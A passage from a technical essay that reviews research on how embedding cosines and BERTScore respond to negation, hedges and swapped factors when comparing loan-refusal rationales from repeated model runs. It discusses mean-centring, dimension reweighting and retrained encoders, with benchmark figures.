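| Encoder | Length of μ | Average cosine of two random sentences |
|---|---|---|
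| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

A cosine of 0.75 is therefore close to what two unrelated sentences get from the first encoder, but a high score from the last. An encoder's name is a poor guide to how it scores unrelated sentences. GIST-all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has almost the same name as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but its average vector has a length of 0.82.

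Cao found the same differences with STS pairs. Pairs that people rated between 0 and 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly got cosines between 0.2 and 0.8. E5 encoders gave these pairs cosines between 0.6 and 1. The cosines rose with the human ratings for every encoder, so the ranking of the pairs was informative even where the values were far too high.

Subtracting μ from every embedding before taking the cosine, called mean-centring, removes the shared direction. If the specific parts are at right angles to μ, which Ren and colleagues assume as an approximation, the effect is

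centred cosine = (cosine − b) / (1 − b), where b = ‖μ‖²

BERTScore's baseline rescaling uses the same formula. With b = 0.72, cosines of 0.95 and 0.80 become 0.82 and 0.29, which makes the gap between them much wider but keeps their order.

Real embeddings fit this assumption only roughly, so some pairs change rank after centring, but the practical gains are small. Ren and colleagues removed the mean direction from the embeddings and tested the encoders on hundreds of tasks. Classification improved clearly for 29 of the 38 encoders and got clearly worse for none, though they had deliberately added encoders with a large μ. In a closer comparison of five encoders, the overall gain was at most 0.7 percentage points, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 lost 0.05 points. A stronger correction called whitening, which evens out the spread of the embeddings in all directions, made all five worse by between 0.6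 and 5.2 points, apparently because some of the unevenness carries useful information.

Anisotropy explains why unrelated texts can score 0.7, but it explains little about why one pair scores higher than another. Centring the embeddings makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't make the encoder much better at comparing reasons.

### Rationales for one decision already share their topic

Topic is useful for sorting a mixed collection, where a text about a loan and a text about a football match should get a low similarity score. Rationales for one decision all explain the same verdict on the same input and use much of the same vocabulary. Because they share a topic, it can't be used to distinguish them.

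Text that all the inputs share also raises all the scores. Ren and colleagues put the same short classification instruction in front of every sentence and recomputed the average embedding, μ, for multilingual-e5-large-instruct. The length of μ rose from 0.85 to 0.93, which implies that the average cosine between random sentences rose from 0.72 to 0.86. A standard opening such as "The application was refused because" probably has a similar effect.

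Suppose that half of an embedding's squared length comes from the direction that all texts share, 40% from what all rationales for this refusal share, and 10% from what is specific to the rationale. If these three parts are at right angles and the specific parts of two rationales have a cosine of s, then the score is 0.9 + 0.1s. Two rationales with unrelated specific parts score 0.90, and two identical rationales score 1.00. The proportions are invented, but they show how the whole difference between agreement and disagreement can fall in a narrow band at the top of the scale. Tone, length and choice of words also affect where a score falls in that band, because the specific part includes them as well as the reasons.

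Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer tested encoders on answers to the same exam problem, which pose the same difficulty. They used 992 handwritten solutions to four problems from a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. A language model turned the handwriting into text in five styles, from a literal transcription to a structured description with fixed headings. Nine embedding mechanisms then turned each text into a vector. Six of the nine are versions of one model from the company Jina, which limits their variety.

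For each of the 122,525 pairs of solutions to the same problem, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer compared the embedding similarity with the difference between the marks that human graders had given. If similar embeddings meant similar marks, the rank correlation would be close to 1. The best combination reached 0.198. Even the pairs with the most similar embeddings differed in their marks almost as much as random pairs did.

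Marks measure reasoning only roughly. Two students can lose the same number of points through different mistakes, or get full marks with different methods, so even a perfect comparison of reasoning would not reach 1. The results also come from one exam, and the language model that transcribed the handwriting may have removed some differences between solutions. Still, 0.198 is very low for a measure that is supposed to capture meaning, and literal transcriptions reached at most 0.142. Rewriting the solutions in a standard form seems to have removed some differences in notation and wording that were unrelated to the physics.

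The best result came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model built for mathematics rather than as an encoder. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer averaged its token vectors. This model still had much the same problem, so the STS ratings and the contrastive loss can't fully explain the weak results.

### Removing the topic leaves the wording

One way to remove the shared topic is to centre on the texts being compared instead of on Wikipedia. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer tried this by subtracting the average embedding of all solutions to the same problem. The correlation for their best combination fell from 0.198 to 0.189, though centring helped some of the other encoders slightly. Centring was also common among the best results when they grouped the solutions into clusters, but even in the best clusters, the marks typically spanned seven to nine points.

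They then wrote 20 statements about a Carnot engine to find out what the embeddings captured. A Carnot engine is an idealised engine that turns part of the heat it receives into work. The fraction it converts is 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_C and T_H are the absolute temperatures of its cold and hot sides. Five statements express this correctly in different words. Each of the five has three flawed versions with almost the same wording: one uses degrees Celsius, one inverts the ratio, and one confuses the work with the heat the engine gives off.

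After centring, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large placed each of the five correct statements beside its own three flawed versions, so the groups followed the wording. An encoder that followed the physics would have placed the correct statements together or grouped the flawed ones by type of mistake. Centring had removed the topic, which left wording as the largest difference between the statements. The groups were less distinct with the ordinary cosine, and Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer attribute this to the shared direction masking the same effect.

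This small experiment used one encoder, and its results are drawings in which similar statements attract each other, with no figures for how strong the grouping was. Many of the flaws change only a symbol or a few words, so we would expect this outcome from averaging over tokens. The statements also describe a law of physics rather than give reasons for a decision, and they differ in whether they are right, while A and F differ in which factor they cite. But A and F are also identical except for one part, so an encoder that groups the Carnot statements by wording would probably not treat them very differently.

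Centring a few texts on their own average also hides how well they agree overall, though it can still show which are closer to each other than to the rest. With two rationales, the average lies halfway between them, so the centred vectors point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1 whatever their content (or undefined if the texts are identical). With n rationales whose centred vectors are about equally long, the average cosine over all pairs is about −1/(n−1). For the seven justifications of one score in the earnings-call study, that would be −0.17 whether or not the models agreed.

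### Reasoning in the steps between sentences

Language models may still represent reasoning despite these weak results. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in how a model's internal vectors change as the model reads an argument. They had GPT-5 write 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrite each one for 20 topics, such as weather or sports, and in four languages. Two texts could then share their logic but not their topic, or the reverse.

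They fed the texts to six language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and averaged the token vectors within each step, which gives every text a path of points. Then they compared the paths in three ways. Position is the cosine between the points themselves. Change is the cosine between the differences from one point to the next. Curvature measures how sharply the path turns, and Zhou and colleagues compared it with an ordinary correlation. The ranges cover the six models:

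| What the texts share | Position | Change between steps | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.74 to 0.89 | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Topic | 0.24 to 0.46 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Logic | 0.21 to 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.46 to 0.58 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that topic and language dominate position, while logic dominates the other two. For position, the figures clearly support this for language, but topic is ahead of logic by only 0.02 to 0.04. The result for the changes is more convincing, because texts with the same logic are about twice as similar as texts with the same topic. A plausible explanation is that topic and language stay the same throughout a text, so subtracting one point from the next cancels most of their effect.

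A sentence embedding is more like a position than a change, so it keeps the part that this subtraction would remove. Comparing rationales by their steps instead would be difficult. A rationale like A has only one sentence, so there is nothing to subtract. Even for texts with the same logic, the similarity of the changes is still below 0.2. That figure comes from the internal vectors of language models, which may behave differently from the output of a sentence encoder.

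The method also depends on the order of the steps. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the steps and reran one of the models, the similarity of changes between texts with the same logic fell from 0.17 to 0.02, while the similarity of positions stayed at about 0.3. Order matters in a proof but often not in a list of reasons. If one rationale cites debt and then a short time in the job, and another cites the same two reasons in reverse, a comparison of steps could treat them as unrelated.

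## Do the scores register a negated or hedged reason?

Adding "not" lowers the score, but a rewording that keeps the meaning can lower it more. Researchers have tested hedges much less than negation, and the few available results look similar.

### A sentence and its own negation

Cao tested negation directly with sentence pairs from an STS dataset. For the first sentence of each pair, a rule-based program wrote a negated version, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then used ten encoders to compute two cosines, one between the sentence and its negation and one between the sentence and its partner in the dataset, and counted how often the negation was closer. The results depend on how similar people had rated the partner, on a scale from 0 to 1:

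| Rating of the partner | Closer to the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (very dissimilar) | The negation, in 99.27% of cases |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly to mostly equivalent) | The negation, in 51.57% of cases |
| 0.8 to 1 (near-paraphrase) | The partner, in 77.25% of cases |

The 99.27% is mostly reasonable, because "The horse is not white" is at least about the same horse, and most people would call it more similar to the original than a sentence about something else. The 77.25% is a bigger problem. Guessing would give 50%, so the scores do register the negation, but in more than a fifth of cases these encoders still place a sentence closer to its denial than to a near-paraphrase. The 77.25% matches the average for the eight newer encoders in a second run on other sentences from the dataset, where the two older ones, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-roberta-large-v1, averaged 72.63%.

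In an example from Cao, people rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. Across nine encoders, the first sentence had cosines of 0.82 to 0.95 with the second and 0.93 to 0.97 with its own negation. The negation scored higher than the second sentence on eight encoders, and the two tied on the ninth.

This example is a slightly unfair test of the encoders. The program's rules suggest that it changed "may help" to "may not help", and if so, the two sentences can both be true.

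*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) contains a more recent example of the same problem. It used SONAR, a multilingual encoder, on a 44-word sentence about grants for which "additional funding may be available". Changing "may" to "may not" gave a cosine of 0.98 with the original, while changing it to "may very well" gave 0.96. The dilution arithmetic for averaged tokens predicts this order, because the first change adds one word and the second adds two. The predicted values are √(44/45) = 0.99 and √(44/46) = 0.98, only slightly above the measured ones. The version with more added words scored lower, even though it still says that funding may be available.

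Neither example is quite like rationale N, and most of Cao's sentences aren't either. The program negates the main verb, so it would turn rationale A into "The application was not refused because the applicant's debt is high relative to income." A reader could take this to mean that the lender approved the loan. In N, the application is still refused and only the reason is denied. Cao's percentages therefore mostly concern denied facts, and the rate for denied reasons could be higher or lower.

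### BERTScore has the same weakness

*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several earlier tests of BERTScore. One used 20 pairs of equivalent and negated sentences, and the BERT-based scores were high for both. Another made translations gradually worse in several ways. The learned metrics' scores fell for most kinds of damage but stayed fairly high for negation.

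The most informative test they describe is DEMETR, a benchmark that adds one flaw to a machine translation and measures how much the score drops. BERTScore had the largest drops for negation (0.21) and for words replaced by their opposites (0.15) of all the metrics in the original study. Anschütz and colleagues ran the same benchmark with the cosines of all-mpnet-base-v2:

| Change to the translation | Drop with all-mpnet-base-v2 |
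|---|---|
| Unrelated text instead | 0.98 |
| Words shuffled | 0.20 |
| Negation | 0.14 |
| A name replaced | 0.12 |
| A word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 |

BERTScore is therefore somewhat more sensitive to negation than this encoder, but 0.21 is still a small drop for a sentence that now means the opposite. With all-mpnet-base-v2, reversing a sentence's meaning lowers the score less than shuffling its words does.

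How well BERTScore registers negation may depend on the model that supplies its token vectors. Zhang and colleagues found that further training of the large RoBERTa on NLI pairs made BERTScore much more robust to the question pairs with swapped words. NLI data contains many contradictions, so this training may also help with negation, though their test didn't cover it. The BERTScore documentation recommends deberta-xlarge-mnli, which was also trained on NLI data, and this is another reason to prefer it to the default.

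### Newer encoders are better, but unevenly

The weakness also appears in methods that predate BERT. Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, tested six such methods on biomedical sentences. Each gave a higher average cosine to pairs in which one sentence negated the other than to pairs that experts rated as highly similar. With Sent2vec, for example, the averages were 0.97 and 0.71. The groups had only 13 and 11 pairs, so the exact values mean little, but the direction was the same for all six methods.

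Cao used a harder benchmark, SemAntoNeg, to test whether this has improved. An encoder has to pick the true paraphrase of a sentence from three candidates that contain negations and opposites. For "Her debt is high", the right choice would be something like "Her debt is not low", and a wrong one "Her debt is not high". Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

| Encoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
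| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 32% |
| Eight newer encoders of similar design (average) | 59% |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 55% |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 59% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 82% |

The last three are built on large language models. The weakness has clearly shrunk since all-mpnet-base-v2, which did no better than guessing and is still one of the most popular encoders. But building an encoder on a large language model doesn't guarantee a better score. SFR-Embedding-2_R has about 7 billion parameters, as does the best encoder, yet it only matched the average of the much smaller encoders. One of those, a multilingual E5 model with 560 million parameters, reached 70%. The best encoder still chose wrongly almost one time in five.

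These three encoders date from 2024, and later ones may well do better. A user can check a newer encoder in a few minutes by scoring some rationales against their negations and paraphrases.

Some researchers skip the encoder and take vectors directly from a language model that generates text. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, compared such vectors with those of two sentence encoders, SBERT and SimCSE. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences around 1,200 words and then vary them. The table gives the average angle between the original and the changed sentence in degrees, so a larger angle means a lower similarity:

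| Model | Synonym swapped in | Opposite swapped in | Negation added | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18 | 27 | 38 | 43 |
| SimCSE | 9 | 21 | 27 | 26 |
| LLaMA3 | 12 | 17 | 22 | 27 |
| Mistral | 11 | 15 | 20 | 26 |
| OpenELM | 9 | 10 | 13 | 20 |

Paraphrases were further from the original than negations for every model except SimCSE, where the two were about equal. The other two language models, LLaMA2 and OLMo, had the same pattern. This is a worse result than Cao's, where near-paraphrases were usually closer to the original than negations were, probably because the paraphrases here changed more of the wording. The language models also placed negations at smaller angles from the original than either encoder did. OpenELM's angle was 13 degrees, a cosine of about 0.97. The five language models here had no extra training for similarity, so these results don't show that encoders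 built on language models, which do get that training, are worse.

### Long rationales and denials without "not"

Most of these tests use single sentences. The dilution arithmetic implies that one "not" counts for even less in a long rationale.

Kersting and colleagues have some larger-scale evidence for this. They took pairs of neighbouring sentences from US federal regulations and had a language model rewrite the second sentence, either lightly or so that it contradicted or distorted the original. They tried to detect the altered pairs by comparing them with the closest match in the regulations. With thresholds that left half the cases undecided, the cosine between embeddings of whole pairs missed 25% of the altered pairs, while the cosine between the steps from the first sentence's embedding to the second's missed 7%.

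The gap between 25% and 7% is approximate, because the altered pairs included distortions as well as contradictions and the two methods left different cases undecided. But it makes sense that an unchanged first sentence hides a change in the second. This suggests comparing long rationales sentence by sentence, although someone then has to decide which sentences correspond.

Longer rationales also raise the question of what the "not" applies to. Take these two:

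- "She was refused because of her debt, not her rent."
- "She was refused because of her rent, not her debt."

The two sentences give opposite reasons but contain exactly the same words in a different order, so a plain average of fixed word vectors would give them a cosine of 1. Searching for the word "not" wouldn't distinguish them either, because both contain it. Models that explain a choice between several factors could easily produce sentences like these.

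Many denials don't contain "not" at all. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, use a linguistic classification with four types of negation. Applied to the loan, they could look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Verbal | "Her debt was not the reason for the refusal." |
| Absolute | "Her debt played no part in the refusal." |
| Affixal | "Her debt was unrelated to the refusal." |
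| Lexical | "The lender disregarded her debt." |

The last type is probably the hardest for the scores to register, since it has no word that marks a negation. The closest evidence comes from sentences with a word replaced by its opposite. In the DEMETR results, the replacement lowered both BERTScore and the cosine by less than an explicit negation did, and Mahajan and colleagues found smaller angles for opposites than for negations with all seven models. But replacing a word with its opposite is not quite the same as denying a reason, since "Refused because her debt is low" still gives debt as the reason, even though low debt is an absurd reason to refuse.

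### Is the negation missing from the embedding or outweighed?

The scores may be high because the encoder loses the negation, in which case only a different encoder can help. Or the embedding may contain the negation, but other differences and similarities count for more in the cosine. A different way of comparing the same embeddings might then be enough.

Here is an invented example of a negation that is outweighed. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, the first for topic, the second for wording and the third for polarity:

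| Text | Topic | Wording | Polarity | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| Paraphrase | 4 | −2 | 1 | 13/21 = 0.62 |
| Negation | 4 | 2 | −1 | 19/21 = 0.90 |

The third number perfectly separates the negation from the other two texts, but the negation still gets the higher cosine because the wording number is twice as large.

The angles from Mahajan and colleagues suggest that real embeddings are somewhat like this. For every model, adding a negation changed the embedding's angle more than swapping in a synonym did, and about twice as much for SBERT. If the models treated "not" as just another word, we would expect a smaller difference. But adding a negation can change more words than swapping in a synonym does ("knew" becomes "did not know"), so this evidence is not conclusive.

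Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, tested the two explanations more directly, using models that match texts to images. They mainly used CLIP, which embeds a text and an image separately and compares them with a dot product. CLIP ranked images almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.94) for "a X" and "no X", where X is an object such as an umbrella. For "no X", an image without the object outscored an image with it only about 12% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

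They then split the embedding of "no X" into a part that points in the same direction as the embedding of "a X" and a part at right angles to it. Ranking the images by the right-angle part alone was correct 68% of the time, so the embedding did contain the negation, but the part shared with "a X" dominated the score. When they multiplied the right-angle part by increasingly large factors, accuracy rose from 12% to about 66%.

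Amplifying the part at right angles didn't work for "neither X nor Y", because that part ranked the images correctly only 17% of the time. It seems to reflect that both objects are prominent in the text, and the embedding has no usable trace of the "neither".

Comparing texts with images also differs from comparing texts with each other, because an image has nothing that corresponds to "not", while two rationales can both contain a negation that their embeddings can match on. The 12% figure would therefore not carry over to rationales, though the explanation might.

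Text-generating models show a similar gap. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested handled plain prompts almost perfectly but did much worse on negated ones. Even so, a negation consistently shifted the probabilities of the two possible answers in one direction. The study concludes that negation affects the models internally but that their answers do not reflect it.

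### Reweighting the embedding

Cao provides the best evidence for sentence encoders, along with a cheap repair. The method leaves the encoder alone and gives more weight to the dimensions that help to separate negations from paraphrases. It needs a set of triplets, each with a text T, a paraphrase P and a negation N. For dimension k, the contribution of one triplet is

vₖ = tₖpₖ / (‖T‖ ‖P‖) − tₖnₖ / (‖T‖ ‖N‖)

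where tₖ, pₖ and nₖ are the entries of the three embeddings. This is the amount that dimension k adds to the cosine with the paraphrase, minus what it adds to the cosine with the negation. Cao averages vₖ over all triplets, divides by the largest average to get v̄ₖ, and sets the weight as

wₖ = exp(a·v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a·v̄ᵢ)

where a controls how strongly the weights differ. Every embedding is multiplied by these weights before the cosine is taken.

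In the invented example above, the contributions of topic, wording and polarity are 0, −8/21 and 2/21. Dividing each by the largest, 2/21, gives 0, −4 and 1. With a = 1, the weights are proportional to 1, 0.02 and 2.72. These weights raise the paraphrase's cosine from 0.62 to almost 1 and lower the negation's from 0.90 to 0.37.

Real gains are more modest. On the choice between a near-paraphrase and a negation, accuracy rose from 77.25% to 81.93% for the eight newer encoders. The correlation of the cosines with human similarity ratings fell by about one percentage point, which is a low price. On SemAntoNeg, weights learned from just 200 examples produced larger gains:

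| Encoders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two older encoders | 34% | 45% |
| Eight newer encoders | 59% | 74% |
| Three built on large language models | 65% | 77% |

Reweighting an embedding can't add information to it, so these gains mean the encoders had recorded at least some of the negation. Overall, the evidence favours the view that a simple "not" is encoded but outweighed. The evidence is weaker for more complicated negation. The two older encoders still chose wrongly more than half the time after reweighting, and "neither" could not be fixed in CLIP.

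The weights also don't transfer well. Those that Cao learned from simple negations improved SemAntoNeg accuracy by only about 2.4 percentage points. Weights for comparing rationales should therefore be learned from triplets of rationales, including denials like N. Writing 200 such triplets would take a few days at most, and a language model could draft them. Mean-centring and BERTScore's baseline rescaling can't replace the learned weights, because neither is aimed at negation.

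### Retraining the encoder

The other repair is to train an encoder further on negated sentences. Anschütz and colleagues built a dataset for this, CANNOT, with 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases. They used it to train all-mpnet-base-v2 further and called the result NegMPNet. On DEMETR, the model's score drop for negation grew from 0.14 to 0.65, and its drop for opposites grew from 0.07 to 0.24, although the negations in CANNOT are mainly simple verbal ones.

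Truong and colleagues trained the same encoder on more varied data. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences and had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each. They discarded results that differed too much from the original wording, which left about 31,000 sentences. Each training triplet combines an original with one of its hedged versions and one of its negated versions, so there are about 31,000 × 2 × 4 = 248,000 triplets. The encoder is trained to place the original close to the hedged version and far from the negated one. They call the dataset HedgeTriple and the encoder HedgeMPNet.

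They compared the encoders on several benchmarks. NevIR has pairs of search queries that differ by a negation, and pairs of documents that each fit one of the queries. An encoder gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing gives 25%. M3-Counterfactual contains biomedical statements that people altered by adding a negation, a hedge or a phrase such as "There is no evidence that". It measures the rank correlation, here times 100, between the cosines and a target of −1 for negations, 0 for missing evidence and 1 for hedges. The last two columns come from MTEB, the general collection of tests:

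| Encoder | NevIR | M3-Counterfactual | Retrieval | STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.10 | 16.20 | 43.10 | 80.28 |
| NegMPNet | 18.08 | 51.29 | 36.12 | 77.58 |
| HedgeMPNet | 40.56 | 47.34 | 35.75 | 77.49 |

On NevIR, all-mpnet-base-v2 does worse than guessing. This can happen because an encoder that ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both queries, so it gets one right and the other wrong, and scores zero for the pair.

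HedgeMPNet is five times as accurate as the original encoder on NevIR, but it still fails on most pairs. A language model that reads both documents together with the query does far better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74.04 without special training, though it is much larger and slower.

Retraining clearly worsens retrieval, or finding texts on a topic. Anschütz and colleagues describe NegMPNet and the original as equal on average across MTEB (57.16 against 58.78), but scores on some tests fell steeply. On FiQA, a search test with financial questions, the score fell from 49.96 to 26.89. Truong and colleagues found that more training data brought larger gains on negation and larger losses elsewhere, with the best balance at about 150,000 triplets.

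Losses in retrieval matter less for comparing rationales than for a search engine, because the rationales already share a topic. The drop in STS is fairly small, at less than three points, but it is more relevant because it suggests that the encoder has become slightly worse at detecting when two texts mean the same thing.

Retraining can also make an encoder less sensitive to other changes. On DEMETR, replacing a name lowered the similarity score by 0.12 with the original encoder but by only 0.04 with NegMPNet. If the same happens with replaced factors, NegMPNet would be better than the original encoder at detecting N but worse at detecting F.

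Further training doesn't always work. Alshehri and colleagues tested five versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained further, most of them specifically on negation. For "no X", each version ranked an image without X above an image with X no more than 19% of the time.

Anschütz and colleagues also trained NegBLEURT, a version of BLEURT, on CANNOT and human ratings of translations. BLEURT is a metric that predicts a quality score for a candidate text given a reference. NegBLEURT's drop for negation on DEMETR was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for BLEURT-20, an established version. NegBLEURT is trained to score a pair of texts directly rather than by the cosine between their embeddings, so in that respect it is closer to the NLI models than to a sentence encoder.

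### Hedges are hardly tested

Truong and colleagues give one of the few direct examples of how cosines respond to certainty. They compared "Global warming is real" with three other sentences. The second column adds the Jaccard index as a measure of word overlap:

| Sentence | Jaccard | all-mpnet-base-v2 | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no doubt that global warming is real." | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
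| "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real." | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| "Global warming is a hoax." | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.39 |

With all-mpnet-base-v2, the flat denial is the closest of the three and the expression of doubt is the furthest away. A measure of certainty would not rank them this way, since doubt lies between assertion and denial. The ranking does fit the word overlap, which is lowest for the doubtful sentence. HedgeMPNet orders the three correctly.

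Three cosines are very little evidence, and the doubtful sentence expresses much more doubt than a typical hedge like "possibly". The grant sentence from Kersting and colleagues is one more case, since "may very well" expresses more confidence than "may". Its cosine is 0.96, so the change barely affected the score, and the two extra words alone could account for most of the difference from 1.

M3-Counterfactual gives hedged statements a target of 1, the highest value, so an encoder does well if it ignores the hedge and responds to the negation. HedgeMPNet's rise on this benchmark from 16.20 to 47.34 therefore does not show that it has learned to register hedges. Training on the negated sentences alone, with ordinary matches in place of the hedged ones, produced a higher score, 53.17. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that none of their benchmarks measures hedging explicitly.

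### Whether a hedge counts as disagreement

HedgeTriple follows the same rule as this benchmark. Truong and colleagues assume that "I will probably go to school" is closer in meaning to "I will go to school" than "I will not go to school" is. That is reasonable, but the training also treats the hedged sentence as a match for the plain one, which rewards the encoder for removing the difference between their embeddings.

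HedgeMPNet's training suits an auditor who only wants to know which factors recur, and who would therefore count H and A as agreeing. It is a poor fit if the auditor wants to know whether the runs express equal certainty that debt was the reason, because HedgeMPNet was trained to ignore that difference between H and A. N disagrees with A on either question, because it rules out the reason A gives.

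A single cosine can't give H a high score for the first question and a low score for the second. An auditor who cares about both needs two measurements, one for the factors and one for how certainly the rationale states them.

The choice of hedges in HedgeTriple makes the problem worse. To get more variety, Truong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a random cue for each sentence from a list of 179. The list includes "possibly" and "probably", but also "unlikely", "doubtful" and "impossible". A sentence like "It is doubtful that her debt was the reason" could therefore enter the training data as a match for A, although most readers would take it as a denial. The list also includes "certainly" and "undoubtedly", which strengthen a claim. It is unclear how many such triplets remain in the final data, so anyone who uses HedgeMPNet for rationales should test it on these words first.

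Searching for hedge words can also miss uncertainty. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier study of scientific writing with the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship." That sentence expresses a lot of uncertainty but contains no hedge word. A lender's model could similarly write, "A closer look at her file would be needed to tell whether her debt was the reason."

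## Do the scores register a changed factor?

Both scores usually fall when a rationale cites a different factor, but often by very little. The drop depends on how similar the new words are to the old ones and how much the rest of the text changes. Swapping one factor for a related one, such as debt for rent, is the hardest change to detect because almost everything else stays the same.

### Eight ways to change a factor

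The table below uses the same idealised arithmetic as for the added "not", in which different words have vectors at right angles.

| Change | From | To | Cosine | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related factor | Rationale A (debt) | Rationale F (rent) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated factor | Rationale A | "The application was refused because the applicant's signature is missing." | 0.70 | 0.70 |
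| Number | "Her debt is 45% of her income." | "Her debt is 95% of her income." | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Roles exchanged | "The applicant owes her landlord money." | "Her landlord owes the applicant money." | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Direction reversed | Rationale A ("high") | Rationale A with "low" | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Factor dropped | "She was refused because of her debt and her short time in the job." | "She was refused because of her debt." | 0.71 | 0.67 |
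| Order of importance | "She was refused mainly for her debt and partly for her rent." | "She was refused mainly for her rent and partly for her debt." | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different conclusion | "She has never owned a credit card, so she is careful." | "She has never owned a credit card, so she is untested." | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The sentences differ in length, so small gaps between rows mean nothing. The two rows at 1.00 are more informative because the sentences in each pair contain the same words in a different order, and only attention can then bring a real score below 1.

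The unrelated factor scores much lower than the related one because it changes more of the sentence. A signature can't be high relative to income, so "missing" has to replace that whole phrase. "Rent" can replace "debt" without any other change.

### Why related factors are the hardest case

The vectors for "debt" and "rent" are not really at right angles. If their cosine is r and the other twelve tokens stay the same, then

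cos(A, F) = (12 + r) / 13

BERTScore's precision, recall and F1 all have the same value, provided that "debt" is the best match for "rent".

| r | Score of A and F |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.923 |
| 0.5 | 0.962 |
| 0.8 | 0.985 |
| 0.95 | 0.996 |

For two related factors, r is probably high. People write about debt and rent in similar contexts, so the two words' vectors start out close. The words around them are also identical in A and F, so attention mixes the same information into both vectors. Swapping the factor keeps the topic, the grammar and twelve of the thirteen words, and the new word's vector is close to the old one's.

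*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measured how much shared wording affects embeddings. It tested nine encoder configurations on 20 texts, each paired with a small edit that reversed its meaning and a complete rewrite that preserved it. The reversals had an average Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the originals, and the rewrites about 0.06. In all 180 comparisons, the rewrite moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal did.

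When the study varied wording and meaning separately, the result changed, and the reversal moved the embedding further than the restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons. So the encoders did respond to the changed meaning, but in ordinary texts the difference in wording had a larger effect. The gap in word overlap is even wider for the loan rationales than for the average pair in this study, since A has a Jaccard index of 0.85 with F and 0 with P. A reversal differs from a factor swap, but both leave most of the wording in place.

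BERTScore has the same problem. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, used German sentences with a flawed machine translation and two correct English versions. One correct version was an independent translation. The other was a post-edit, meaning that a person had corrected the machine's text and left the rest alone. They checked whether BERTScore rated the two correct versions as closer to each other than the flawed translation was to the reference. When the reference was the independent translation, this was easy. When it was the post-edit, the flawed translation shared most of its wording with the reference:

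| Error in the translation | Independent reference | Post-edit as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 98.2% correct | 46.2% correct |
| Missing word | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Words in the wrong order | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Word left in German | 100% | 72.7% |

BERTScore almost always chose the better text when neither had an advantage in wording. When the flawed text had that advantage, BERTScore did no better on most errors than guessing, which would give 50%. It did better on the word left in German, probably because that word's vector is far from that of any English word in the reference. This fits the formula, in which a replacement with a low r lowers the score more.

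These are translated sentences, many with several errors, and some of the errors are only grammatical. BERT-based scoring has also improved since 2021. But comparing rationales from one model is similar to the harder test, because repeated runs tend to share phrasing. Hanna and Bojar suggest that BERTScore is better suited to comparing very different systems than to comparing several outputs of one system. If this holds for rationales, BERTScore would be less reliable for comparing repeated runs of one model than for comparing different models.

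### Opposites, exchanged roles and broader terms

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) used the same encoders to compare several kinds of change to a sentence. Its program turns a sentence into a graph that records who does what to whom, changes one part of the graph by a fixed rule, and writes a new sentence from the altered graph. The researchers kept a new sentence only if an NLI model was more than 90% confident that it contradicted the original. Two people checked samples and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

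They then gave 29 encoders about 13,000 triplets, each with a sentence, a true paraphrase and an altered version. An encoder fails if it places the altered version at least as close to the original as the paraphrase:

| Alteration | Example for the loan | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "high" becomes "low" | 30.96% |
| Negation | "is high" becomes "is not high" | 29.17% |
| Roles exchanged | the landlord owes the applicant | 20.84% |
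| Element removed | "relative to income" is left out | 10.33% |
| Broader term | "debt" becomes "finances" | 8.69% |

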